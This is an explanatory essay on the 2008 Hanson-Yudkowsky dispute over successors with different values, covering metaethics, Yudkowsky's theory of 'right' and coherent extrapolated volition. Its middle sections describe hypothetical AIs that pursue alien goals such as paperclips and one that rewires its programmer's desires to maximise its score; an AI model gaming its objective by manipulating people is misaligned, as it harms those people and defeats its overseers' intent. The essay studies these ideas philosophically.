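# Metaethics and the dispute over descendants whose values differ from ours

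## What did Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about in 2008?

Since 2008, the American writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson have disagreed about how much it matters if our descendants want different things from what we want. Later humans will probably differ from us in their values, as we differ from medieval peasants, and artificial minds could differ far more. Yudkowsky holds that most futures run by minds with alien values would be nearly worthless. Hanson expects values to go on changing, as they always have, and finds much of the change tolerable. Their dispute may depend on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true, and what would make them true.

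Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and has spent much of his career on what he calls Friendly AI, meaning artificial intelligence whose goals are reliably good for people. In 2008 the two were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, which the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page describes as a group blog on the systematic mistakes humans make and how to correct them. Yudkowsky's posts later moved to a new site, LessWrong, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his own blog.

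In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in which an AI improves its own design until it far outstrips everyone else. Yudkowsky thought such a leap likely and Hanson did not, and most of the posts are about that. The disagreement bears on values because a sudden leap could give a single machine overwhelming power. On 7 December, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's fear that only such a machine's values would make it treat others as more than raw material. Hanson expected many agents of comparable strength, who would keep the peace through law and property, so he had less need to ask what any one of them wanted.

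### The exchange under "Two Visions Of Heritage"

On 9 December Hanson posted "Two Visions Of Heritage", in which he suggested that he and Yudkowsky disagreed because they had different views of what the future would inherit from the past.

Hanson's own view was that innovations accumulate slowly, as small separable pieces he called "content". Living cells, human minds and the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies all contain them. Competition produced these innovations, and they carry beliefs and values, mostly unstated. Older layers grow more slowly than newer ones, so people switch to the newer when they can, as they did from hunting to farming. Hanson thought that within the next century minds might move from biological brains to manufactured hardware and become "ems" (emulations), which are working copies of particular human brains, run as software. Later still, people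 might make AIs by moving the content of such minds into new architectures. He wrote that as all this accumulates, "our beliefs and values should continue to change", using "should" to make a forecast rather than a recommendation.

On this view the present generation can do little for the future except avoid disasters, so that the pile survives and grows. Some people now alive might live on as ems, "ancients" at the margins of a far richer world, but they could not expect to own most of it. Hanson thought future agents would be unwilling to enforce a property system that gave a few ancients most of the world's income, just as nobody today enforces one in which a few firms own every word and charge for each use. More limited rights, such as those to land or sunlight, would probably hold, because future people would need them to keep the peace among themselves. Even a tiny share of that much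 wealth would be plenty to live on.

Hanson retold Yudkowsky's view in the language of Genesis. In his retelling, evolution, a blind but prolific creator, at last makes creatures who can see and love. A team of geniuses, probably already alive, learns enough about minds to write a seed AI, which grows with little warning until it has taken over the world. The AI reinvents everything from raw data and has little use for biology or culture, so all earlier heritage except the team's design and loves could vanish more thoroughly than in the Flood. If the team was wise, the AI, "a God to rule us all", forever loves what its makers told it to love; otherwise the universe becomes a random horror. Hanson called his own version a dry account of small individuals and impersonal forces and Yudkowsky's a grand saga about a few mythic heroes, and he wondered how anyone could begin to compare them.

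Yudkowsky commented that the portrait did not represent his views "even poorly". He did not elaborate, and instead questioned Hanson's own sentence about changing values. He said Hanson did not seem very upset by the process and asked him for an example of a change that might occur. He also asked whether there were changes Hanson would not accept, or would regard as an overwhelming disaster.

Yudkowsky's questions rested on an argument about utility functions. A person's utility function represents their values by scoring every possible world according to how good that person thinks it is. Powerful agents push the world toward whatever scores well on their own functions. If very few future agents share yours, Yudkowsky wrote, one would "naively" expect the future they make to score very low on it. Someone who stays calm about this must think that "essentially arbitrary future agents" will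 bring about some of what he values anyway. Yudkowsky therefore asked what good the future would contain "even if almost no one values this good in itself". If the answer was "nothing", he argued, then Hanson had described a universe empty of value, and we should take almost any risk to prevent it. He also asked Hanson to explain, step by step, how a poor majority of AIs would come to throw out a legal system that favoured the ancients.

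The argument does not depend on moral facts, only on a person who cares how the world turns out and judges the future by their own values. Its weak point is the word "naively", because the inference can fail in two ways. Future agents might share many of that person's values, in which case the agents are not arbitrary. Or they might pursue other goals and produce what that person values as a by-product, much as a baker who wants money provides strangers with breakfast.

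Hanson replied briefly that he had written the post because Yudkowsky had suggested looking deeper for the core of their disagreement, and that his vision was "of a universe as it is", not as he wanted it to be. As an example, he said that ems might be only mildly upset at death when many other recent copies of them still lived. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not seem terrible to him. He said he would consider a separate post on rebellion against legacies.

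Hanson's ems supply the example Yudkowsky had asked for, but the example includes no change that Hanson would refuse and no good that arbitrary agents would bring about. It is also a mild example, because an em with a copy from yesterday loses only a day of memories when it dies. A person today who believed the same of herself might take death calmly too, without any change in what she fundamentally cares about. And ems start out as copies of human brains, so they are about as far from arbitrary agents as a successor could be. Someone can accept everything Hanson wrote about ems and still have no answer to Yudkowsky about a mind with no human ancestry.

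Two days later Yudkowsky listed his positions. He objected most strongly to the idea that programmers would write their own loves into the machine. He wanted them to have the AI work out what the whole human species would settle on after reflection, a proposal he had published in 2004 as coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Hanson answered that "even very meta loves are loves". Wanting the machine to follow everyone's considered wishes is still one man's wish, he argued, and many people would take an attempt to carry it out as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who voluntarily cuts a pie into three shares shows that she values fairness, but she has not done the same thing as someone who seizes the whole pie. That is a good defence against the charge of greed, but it does not refute Hanson's smaller point that somebody has to choose the procedure and others may object to the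 choice.

### Four separate disagreements

Yudkowsky and Hanson could be disagreeing about predictions of future values, first-order values, metaethics, or how much control anyone can have. Their posts of December 2008 do not separate these questions. Grandparents who suspect that their grandchildren will grow up without the family's language could disagree in the same ways. They may disagree about whether it will happen, or agree that it will and disagree about whether it is a loss. If they agree that it is a loss, they may still disagree about whether its badness is a fact or only a name for how they feel. Even if they agree on all of this, they may disagree about whether anything they do, short of confining the children, would make a difference.

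Yudkowsky and Hanson both expect values to change if nobody intervenes, so their predictions overlap more than their tone suggests. They disagree about who our successors will be. Hanson imagines minds that inherit most of their content from ours, generation by generation. By default, Yudkowsky expects researchers with shallow insight to build an AI that modifies itself haphazardly. Its values shift until it becomes clever enough to protect its goals, and then they stay fixed permanently. Hanson's future agents would therefore be more closely related to us than Yudkowsky's. This alone could explain much of the difference in mood, since a reader who shared all of Yudkowsky's values but expected Hanson's future might not worry much.

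First-order values are views about what is good or right, such as "pleasure is good" or "it is bad when a mind is destroyed". People who agree on every forecast about ems can still disagree about how bad it is when an em dies but its copies survive, because their first-order values differ. Somebody who cares about the survival of a personality will see little harm in it, while somebody who thinks each separate stream of experience matters will see a death like any other.

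Yudkowsky believed that a well-designed AI could rewrite itself a billion times with a guarantee that its goals would stay the same, so whoever set them carefully at the start would set them permanently. Hanson doubted that anyone would be in a position to do this. On 15 December, Yudkowsky asked him what he would do if someone granted him unlimited power. Hanson said he would think very carefully, take advice and make "no sudden moves". He approved of Yudkowsky's working on such plans, but worried that people who overestimated the chance of the scenario would neglect other issues. At least in that conversation, he did not object in principle to steering the values of the future, but thought the opportunity was unlikely to arise.

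In a later exchange on LessWrong, Hanson wrote that it was "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to deviate from ours, as ours have from our ancestors', and that trying to prevent this through a world government looked riskier than letting it happen. Vladimir Nesov replied in a post titled *Value Deathism*. He argued that people who believe death is unavoidable tend to persuade themselves that it is unreal or even desirable, and that people who believe value change is unavoidable do the same. Whether a loss can be prevented has no bearing on whether it is a loss. One commenter objected that a person who longs to square the circle should stop wanting to after learning that it is impossible. But that is advice about what to pursue, and a doctor can stop trying to cure a patient and still think the death is bad. Nesov's charge is only half fair to Hanson, though, because Hanson concedes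 with "if not ideal" that something is lost, and he weighs that loss against the dangers of trying to prevent it.

### Metaethics, realism and reflective endorsement

Two sisters argue about whether to tell their father that his illness is terminal. They are having a first-order argument, about the right thing to do. If their brother then asks whether there is a correct answer at all, or only three people with different feelings, he is asking a metaethical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes the field similarly, as an attempt to step back from a particular moral debate and examine the assumptions its participants share. Some metaethicists early in the twentieth century went further and held that their work had no practical implications. The entry calls that doubtful. If they were right, no theory about the nature of value could affect how worried anyone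 should be about alien minds.

A moral realist takes moral claims at face value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) opens with the example "Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise". Like "Nyx is a black cat", this sentence is meant to report a fact, and it is true if things are as the speaker claims. Some philosophers require no more than this for realism. The version that matters for successor minds is stronger and holds that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. On this view, Nigel would be bound by his promise even if he and all his neighbours thought otherwise, and so, presumably, would a machine that had made one. Realism does not specify what is good. One realist may think that only pleasure matters and another that promises matter more, and they would judge a galaxy full of contented machines very differently.

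Anti-realists deny that there are such independent truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses a diamond to explain one version, non-objectivism. The diamond would consist of carbon whatever we believed, but it would be worth less money if everybody came to think so. Non-objectivists think that moral facts exist but resemble the price more than the carbon. Other anti-realists go further. The noncognitivist A. J. Ayer thought that calling stealing money wrong states nothing true or false, and is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists think that we do try to state facts when we make moral claims but always fail, which is roughly what an atheist thinks about claims that God loves us.

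Anti-realism does not by itself require anyone to be relaxed about alien values. A non-objectivist can consistently hold that cruelty is wrong whoever commits it, including an alien. People often take anti-realism to mean "anything goes", but that confuses it with relativism, the view that a moral claim can be true for one person or group and false for another.

Hanson stated no metaethical position in the heritage exchange. In an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judges that Yudkowsky's outlook rests centrally on anti-realism, although the label fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's own theory of the word "right". Lewis, a realist, feared a generation with the power to fix the values of all later ones. He likened elders who pass on a morality they are also bound by to old birds teaching young birds to fly, and elders who believe in no such morality to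 poultry-keepers, who shape the birds for their own purposes. Carlsmith thinks that critics of Yudkowsky, including Hanson, often draw on a similar worry. He adds that the nature of the worry depends on whether realism is true, which is a good reason to separate the question of control from the question of moral truth.

Reflective endorsement is a way of judging values by asking whether a person would approve of them after learning all about them and thinking calmly. It does not begin by asking whether moral truths exist. A man who notices after five years in debt collection that he no longer feels sorry for anyone would probably not have approved of that change at the outset. A woman who becomes more patient with the old after nursing her mother through a long illness would probably have been glad to know she would change that way. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard made the idea prominent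 in her Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard, 1992), which describe a test that an impulse must pass before a person may treat it as a reason to act. According to a passage that Philosophy News reproduces, Kant's test is "one of reflective endorsement" and not one of knowledge or truth. A realist can use the same test to look for the moral truth, while some anti-realists think there is nothing further to find.

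### Two meanings of "drift"

In his list of 11 December, Yudkowsky warns that a self-modifying AI may "introduce value drift". LessWrong's *Value Drift* page defines the term loosely as change in the values of a person or an AI over time, often in ways nobody intended. It counts personal growth among the human causes, so the debt collector and the patient daughter have both drifted by this definition. For the term to imply criticism, it needs a narrower sense, such as change that those who held the earlier values would not endorse on reflection. Change that they would endorse is then moral growth, and "value change" can serve as the neutral term for both.

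Hanson means something different by drift, although he has also used the phrase "value drift". The Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* records a session in which he gave a talk titled "Value Drift". In *Our Big Oops*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, he describes "cultural drift". He argues that cultures stay well adapted only while there are many of them and the badly adapted ones die out. When variety and selection weaken, norms drift away from what is adaptive, and his leading example is falling fertility. He judges a way of life by whether it can sustain itself, regardless of whether anyone approves of it.

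Either kind of drift can happen without the other. Suppose a couple raises one child in comfort instead of eight in poverty, and their great-grandparents, fully informed, would have been delighted. This is not value drift, but Hanson thinks that a culture in which everyone does the same is on its way to extinction. Now suppose a peaceful people turns cruel during a century of war and survives because of it. Their culture has adapted well, but their ancestors would be appalled. A reader who misses this difference will think Hanson has simply switched sides, since changing values did not trouble him in 2008 and drifting culture has alarmed him since.

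Yudkowsky asked Hanson, in effect, how bad it would be if successor minds, whether later humans, ems or AIs, came to hold most of the power and wanted things that we would not want even after long reflection. Metaethics may not provide the answer, though it seems the natural place to look, because realists and anti-realists can each disagree among themselves. One realist may trust clever machines to discover the moral truth, while another may fear that they will discover it and not care. Some anti-realists may see alien values as no worse than ours, while others resist them as hard as they can. The main question is whether realism, anti-realism or the standard of reflective endorsement can settle the matter. If none of them can, the answer must also depend on what the successors are like, how they treat those with less power, and what we care about.

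## What does Yudkowsky mean by "right"?

Five months before the exchange about heritage, Yudkowsky published a theory of what the word "right" means. He developed it in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, now known as the metaethics sequence, and presented *The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky 2008) as their culmination. He wanted to build a machine that does what is right, so he needed to know what the machine should compute. The theory also bears on successor minds, because it gives an answer to whether a world can become good through its inhabitants' approval.

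### From a railway track to a large computation

Yudkowsky starts with a child on a railway track and an approaching train. A switch will stop the train, a string flips the switch, and a button pulls the string. If someone should save the child, then she should flip the switch, and therefore pull the string, and therefore press the button. Yudkowsky writes that value "flows backward along arrows of causality", from outcomes to the actions that cause them. Some people can imagine that a child's life has no value, but hardly anyone can imagine a morality in which, with nothing else at stake, she should save the child and should pull the string but should not press the button.

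The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that the only way to press the button might be to shoot a man so that he falls on it. Yudkowsky answered that wrongness also flows backward from the shooting, and outweighs the rightness. Ord replied that philosophers normally add up goodness and badness, not rightness and wrongness. He thought it would be simpler to compare whole courses of action and choose the best. Ord's version is tidier, but the rest of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the difference.

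Tracing value backward explains why to press the button, but not why to save the child. Anyone who stops asking "why?" too early is easy to exploit. Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who says that you should give him your wallet because then he will have your money, and he should have your money. Every chain of reasons has to end in something that people value for itself, which Yudkowsky calls a terminal value, but people argue about terminal values too, as they once did about slavery.

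Yudkowsky then stops asking what is right and asks how a brain comes to label things "right". He describes a simple machine that plans how to save a child. It works forward from its possible actions, marking every situation it can reach, and backward from situations in which the child lives, marking every situation that leads to one of them. When a situation has both marks, the machine has found a plan and carries it out. The backward mark corresponds to the word "should", but the machine would run the same way if the programmer named the mark "Xybliz".

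Yudkowsky argues that in humans, "should" labels the output of a similar process with a far longer specification. The specification covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much more. Nobody can write this computation down, because it is too large and people can no more inspect it than they can list their own neurons. They still use it constantly, much as native speakers use rules of grammar that they could not state.

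The computation includes both a person's present values and the arguments that would change her mind if she heard them, so she can be wrong about what is right. If some argument would have moved a Roman slave-owner to free his slaves, then he was mistaken by a standard that was already his, and the values he lived by only approximated it. Yudkowsky intended coherent extrapolated volition to work out where such arguments lead.

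Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment about counting to answer readers who conclude that the brain must be making rightness up, since physicists will never find it in an atom. Suppose our brains automatically tagged every group of objects with its remainder after division by five, so that 17 apples looked "two-ish" in the way that they look red. Nobody could find two-ishness inside the apples, but it would still be true that they were two-ish and false that they were three-ish, because there is a definite way to compute the answer. The comparison explains well how moral claims could be true in a purely physical world. It does less to explain why anyone should care about them, since nobody worries about remainders.

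### One-place functions and the pill

Whether someone is foreign depends on the person and the place, while whether something is magnetic depends only on the object. A Norwegian is foreign in Lima but not in Oslo. A programmer would call "foreign" a two-place function and "magnetic" a one-place function, where "places" are the function's inputs. Yudkowsky's own example is "sexy", which can be either kind. If it means "attractive to whoever is looking", its inputs are the admirer and the object admired. If it means attractive by one particular standard, which he labels Sexiness_20934, its only input is the object.

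Yudkowsky holds that we use "right" as a one-place word, Right(act), with the standards already filled in. We do not look inside anyone's head to find them. If "right" were a two-place word, Right(person, act), we would look up the person's standards and apply them to the act.

Suppose someone slips a nurse a pill that makes her want to kill her patients. If "right" depends on the standards of the person acting, then killing them becomes right as soon as the pill works. If it depends only on the act, killing them stays wrong, because the patients would still die. The nurse might kill them anyway, but Yudkowsky would say that something other than morality was then controlling her. We are judging her with undrugged brains, but his explanation goes further. In his view, the word "right", as we use it today, refers to a computation in which her new wish to kill does not make killing acceptable.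 Almost everybody agrees with him that killing the patients would still be wrong, so a theory on which wanting something makes it right has a serious problem.

Ord suggested summarizing the theory as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky 2008). He imagined an AI whose programmer has tried to give it the principle "Do what I want", and which scores possible worlds by how much they contain of what the programmer wants and how strongly he wants it. Twenty units of something he weakly wants score 20, while thirty units of something he strongly wants score 60. If the thing he weakly wants is hard to get, the AI does best by altering him until he strongly wants something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it. This result would horrify us, so we cannot be judging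 futures simply by whether the people in them get whatever they have come to want.

Yudkowsky compares two calculators that are each given 2 + 3. One computes the sum of two and three, while the other computes what it is about to display, so any number it displays is correct. He says human moral thought resembles the ordinary calculator. People ask what will keep their friends from harm, how everyone can have more fun, and about a thousand other things, and they can get the answer wrong. They do not ask "What will I decide?", which any decision would answer correctly. They also cannot inspect the circuits in their own brains, so no programmer can simply copy the question into a machine.

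Ord raised the case of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that what Mary should do, in the ordinary sense of "should", depends partly on the arguments that would persuade her, so she should do what serves everyone's pleasure. This brings him closer to Ord's summary than his rejection of it suggests, since on both accounts better information can reveal what Mary should have been doing all along. The accounts differ if a drug changes what a fully informed Mary would attempt. Such a drug would change what she should do under Ord's formula but not under Yudkowsky's.

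### Minds that no argument moves

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Yudkowsky 2008) argues that for any argument, however good, some possible mind would reject it. A mind is a physical system. If one mind signals its assent to an argument by setting a transistor to +3 volts, an engineer could build a near copy in which a little grey man climbs out from beneath the transistor at that moment and sets it to −3 volts. Yudkowsky thinks people resist this conclusion because they picture a ghost in every machine, with a core of good sense that would override bad programming. He also thinks we can't avoid the conclusion by stripping a mind of all its assumptions until only pure reason is left, because a mind without its code could no more reason than a rock could.

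His standard example of such a mind is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand a lecture on cruelty well enough to pass an exam on it, but it would act on what it had learned only where that helped it make paperclips.

This argument establishes that we cannot define a moral truth as one that every possible mind would accept. It concerns which minds are possible, not how common they are or whether anyone is likely to build one. It does not refute moral realism, because, as *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out, Yudkowsky meant it to cover mathematics and science as well. An engineer could also install a grey man who blocks assent to "2 + 2 = 4", and the equation would still be true. Allan Crossman, who often commented on these posts, made a similar point about ethics: there could be an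 objective morality that nobody could persuade a paperclip maximiser to follow.

He put the same ideas into a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky 2008), about a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles. The Pebblesorters cannot explain what makes a heap correct, and Yudkowsky leaves the reader to notice that correct heaps have a prime number of pebbles. An ancient leader proclaimed a heap of 91 (7 times 13) correct, and his admirers built many like it, but later generations saw the error and scattered them all. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, the two factors of 1,957.

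Some Pebblesorters, the Heap Relativists, think that opinions about heaps only follow changing fashions, and they warn that an AI might settle on heaps of 8. Most other Pebblesorters find this absurd. They are sure that a mind the size of a planet would immediately see that 8 is wrong, so they build one without worrying about its goals.

The Relativists are wrong about heaps, because being prime is a matter of fact and the Pebblesorters have been getting better at recognising it. They are right to worry about the AI, which, like human readers, could know exactly which heaps are prime and not care. One commenter replied that a clever AI would realise what its makers meant by "correct", and would build prime heaps if they had programmed it to build correct ones. The AI would understand the word, but the Pebblesorters in the story have not programmed it to build correct heaps, because they expect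 it to come to do so on its own. Another commenter thought the analogy strained, because human morality is much more complicated than prime numbers. That does weaken the parable as an account of moral progress, since nobody can check that the abolition of slavery was an improvement in the way that anyone can check that 91 is not prime.

### Can the approval of descendants make something right?

The truth of the sentence "if all our descendants come to approve of killing everyone who reaches seventy, doing so will be right" depends on what "right" means. A robust realist believes in moral truths that do not depend on us, a speaker relativist judges a moral claim by the standards of the person making it, and an expressivist, such as Ayer, takes it to express only an attitude. It also helps to consider the simpler sentence "killing everyone who reaches seventy is right", as said by the descendants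 who approve.

| Theory | "If they all approve of X, X will be right", as we say it today | "X is right", as the approving descendants say it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed computation (Yudkowsky) | False. Approval by itself does not make X pass the test that our word names. | If their word names a different computation, they may be saying something true, but it is not about rightness. |
| Speaker relativism | False, unless our own standards tell us to defer to theirs. | True, if X fits their standards. |
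| Robust realism | False. Approval does not create moral facts. | True only if X is right whatever they think. |
| Expressivism (Ayer's version) | Neither true nor false. It voices a willingness to defer to our descendants, which few of us feel. | Neither true nor false. It voices their approval, which we can oppose. |

None of the four theories makes the sentence true in the sense most of us would mean it. That would require a cruder relativism, under which an act is right whenever the people of its time approve of it. Very few people believe this about the past, since it would make slavery right in ancient Rome.

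The descendants' approval of X could still be evidence that X is right. If they had learned something we do not know, and it would have persuaded us too, Yudkowsky would say that X had been right all along and they had discovered it. Similarly, a doctor who hears that all later doctors recommend a treatment has good reason to think it works, though their recommendation does not make it work.

### Realism, or relativism under another name?

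Yudkowsky and the speaker relativist disagree only about what the descendants are saying, and only slightly. Both hold that the descendants speak truly, but the relativist thinks they are talking about what is right by their own standards, while Yudkowsky thinks they are talking about something other than what is right. Many of his readers suspected that he was a relativist using different terms.

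In the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, Hanson urged Yudkowsky to summarize his theory, since even intellectuals who write long books have to state their core claims in a sentence or two. He also asked whether the arguments that would sway us would sway us to act, or only to agree that an act is "moral". In the first case, Hanson said, morality is what we would want if we had thought everything through. In the second, we might agree and still do something else, and Yudkowsky still had to explain what we would be agreeing to.

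Yudkowsky replied that he preferred to write first and summarize afterwards. He added that we need a separate word for the values that concern other people and that we expect others to share, and that these values do not always determine what we decide to do. On this view, a man can sincerely judge that he ought to visit his mother but still stay at home. *Morality as Fixed Computation*, published a few days later, comes closer to an answer. It says that when people agree that an act is right, they agree that it answers the question about saving people, having fun, controlling their own lives and so on. But "and so on" covers most of the content, so Hanson had reason to think that Yudkowsky still hadn't supplied it.

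Crossman raised the charge of relativism, asking why we should choose one morality, such as "Morality_8472", over another, such as "Morality_11283", when each gives definite answers about what is right by its own standards. Yudkowsky pointed out that Crossman's question used the word "should". Either that "should" already refers to some morality, or it is unclear what Crossman was asking. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (Yudkowsky 2008), he argues that someone who knew nothing at all about morality would have no reason to favour one way of looking for it over another. Even deciding to think about the question requires a mind that already works in some particular way.

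This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to choose a morality from no standpoint at all. It does not fully answer Crossman's objection, because a paperclip maximiser could defend its own standard in the same way. One commenter also denied that the "should" has to be moral, suggesting that we could use ethically neutral standards of good reasoning to ask which morality is rationally preferable. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that those standards, too, belong to particular minds. The commenter's suggestion succeeds only if good reasoning favours one morality over another, which many realists believe and Yudkowsky denies.

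Yudkowsky treats G. E. Moore's open question similarly. Moore argued in 1903 that whatever we propose as the meaning of "good", we can always sensibly ask whether things of that kind are good. Yudkowsky compares "Why is happiness good?" to "Why does 4 = 4?", where the answer comes so fast that there hardly seems to be anything to explain. If "good" stands for happiness, survival, justice and other such things, then happiness is already part of what "good" means.

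In a comment on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Crossman argued that Yudkowsky was a relativist in the usual sense, because only the computations themselves rank one person's computation above another's. Another commenter, Roko, agreed. A third defended Yudkowsky by calling the paperclip maximiser an abomination, and doubted that a relativist could pass such a judgment on something so alien. That defence fails because a speaker relativist can condemn anything that violates his own standards. LessWrong's page on metaethics describes Yudkowsky as a cognitivist, someone who thinks moral sentences are true or false, but not as a moral realist. That fits Carlsmith's judgment that anti-realism is central to Yudkowsky's outlook.

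The disagreement is largely about what realism requires. Yudkowsky is a realist if realism requires only that killing the patients would be wrong whatever anyone came to want, but not if it requires a moral truth that gives every mind, including a paperclip maximiser, a reason to act. Only facts about us explain why our word "right" names this computation and not another.

A tailor could do something similar by defining a "yard" as the length of a wooden rod as it is today. If the rod later shrinks, the yard stays the same length, even though the rod originally determined it. Philosophers call this rigidifying. Some hold a dispositional theory of value, on which a thing is good if we would value it under ideal conditions. In its simple form, the theory implies that changing us would change what is good. A rigidified version refers to us as we actually are, so taking the pill would not change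 what is good. David Lewis, who defended a dispositional theory in 1989, suspected that rigidifying makes the worry about relativism harder to express without removing it. If we had been different, we would have used the word "good" the same way, but it would have applied to different things.

Lewis's suspicion applies to Yudkowsky as well. Yudkowsky insists that "right" does not mean "what we would want", and that it is about people's lives, happiness and freedom. But our minds determine that the word refers to those things. According to LessWrong, the nearest view in academic philosophy is Frank Jackson's moral functionalism. Jackson thinks that moral words get their meaning from a network of ordinary opinions, such as that pain is bad and that fairness matters, once people have refined those opinions through reflection. "Right" then names whatever property best fits the network. Both theories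 allow people to use the word correctly without being able to define it, and both work best if reflection leads everybody to much the same conclusions.

Yudkowsky's theory has a problem that robust realism avoids. Suppose two sisters disagree about euthanasia, and still disagree after learning every fact and hearing every argument. On his theory, each now uses "right" to refer to a different computation, and each is saying something true. They no longer contradict each other, just as two people don't contradict each other when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". Most of us would think the sisters still disagree about the same thing. Yudkowsky can say that they still want incompatible things, but a relativist can say that too.

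### Do all humans mean the same thing?

Cases like the sisters' would be rare if all human beings ran the same computation, as Yudkowsky's answer to Moore requires. He claims that when he says "that big function" and you say "right", you are both referring to the same computation. Several commenters replied that he had assumed this without showing it. One described Bob, who thinks that the right act is whatever satisfies the most preferences, and Sally, who follows only rules that any rational agent could will everyone to follow. If both still hold these views after full reflection, they are using different functions, so it does not help that each uses "right" as a one-place function. Another commenter suggested that a father might feel it right to leave a child on the track if that child had been torturing his own.

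After reading the early comments, Yudkowsky added a passage to *The Meaning of Right* explaining how far he expected agreement to extend. He does not expect any argument to persuade a paperclip maximiser, but he sees good reason to hope that the values of "neurologically intact humans" overlap, because they share an evolved psychology and a liking for symmetry and simplicity in moral argument. Three people who find a pie will all think of dividing it into thirds. Yudkowsky says the fair division is still a third each even if one of them is a psychopath who demands the whole pie.

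Yudkowsky himself calls these reasons for hope, and they fall well short of evidence that reflective people would agree. People have long disagreed about punishment, sex and the treatment of strangers despite sharing a psychology. One commenter asked whether we are built to agree after enough discussion, or only "to mistakenly expect to agree". Nobody in the thread could answer that, and a priori arguments about possible minds don't help.

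Partial agreement might be enough for some purposes. One commenter argued that Yudkowsky's computation could not exactly match anyone else's, so everyone else had a duty to stop him from building an AI on it. Another replied that Yudkowsky's morality was probably within about one per cent of his own, and that he would much rather live under it than under a paperclip maximiser. On this view, successors can share our meaning of "right" to different degrees. Our great-grandchildren might mean nearly what we mean, while a mind with no human ancestry might mean nothing like it. But if humans already differ a good deal, we need to specify whose values "our values" are before comparing successors' values with them.

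On Yudkowsky's theory, our successors' approval of their world cannot make it good. Suppose that minds descended from ours fill the galaxy with iron atoms and, after a million years of thought, are all delighted with the result. Their delight does not make iron atoms worth having, just as the pill does not make it right for the nurse to kill.

Their delight might count in another way, because the computation Yudkowsky describes includes people's happiness and their control over their own lives. If the minds in the iron galaxy have feelings, a human judge could count their happiness as a real good, even while thinking the iron worthless. How much it should count is a first-order moral question. Yudkowsky tells his readers that, unless they can build a Friendly AI, his metaethics will not settle such debates and they should return to the moral arguments they were having before. So Hanson could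 accept Yudkowsky's whole account of "right" and still reply that a world of prosperous ems would be fairly good by our own standards.

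## How can moral growth be told apart from mere drift in values?

Yudkowsky never wanted to freeze human values as they are. On his account of "right", a slave-owner was already mistaken if some argument would have changed his mind. Some changes in values are therefore corrections, while others are damage, as when the nurse swallows the pill. Anyone who worries about successor minds needs a way to tell corrections from damage, preferably before the change happens, because those who have changed will probably be content with it.

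*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes the goal, abbreviated CEV, that Yudkowsky would give a very powerful AI. One of his aims was to leave room for moral growth. It chilled him how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and he wondered which of our own habits would look as bad in a few years, suggesting that sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages might be among them. He wanted the AI to work out in advance what we would come to regret.

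### Coherent extrapolated volition

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A while his "volition" is for box B, and that giving him box A does not help him. The case is easy because learning where the diamond is would change Fred very little. It gets harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and someone asks him how to program one. He would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. But some of his existing wishes already bear on the question, since he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

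Yudkowsky defines CEV, in what he calls poetic terms, as what we would wish under several conditions. "If we knew more" covers the case of Fred and the diamond. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers desires that people disown. Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of what Fred wants. "Had grown up farther together" has the imagined people develop in one another's company, since nobody develops normally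 in isolation.

Yudkowsky's remaining conditions concern disagreement and the procedure itself. The machine should act where people's development "converges rather than diverges" and where their wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and should leave options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not made yet. A person's volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", meaning that it should include only the desires she would want it to include. The last condition, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

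He also offers rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when there may be a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if offered it and complain if you weren't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated answer to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious. At long distance, it would baffle you completely.

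Distance is the most useful of these for telling growth from drift. Suppose our distant future selves will very probably value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He would give distant selves strong power to prevent things but little power to start them.

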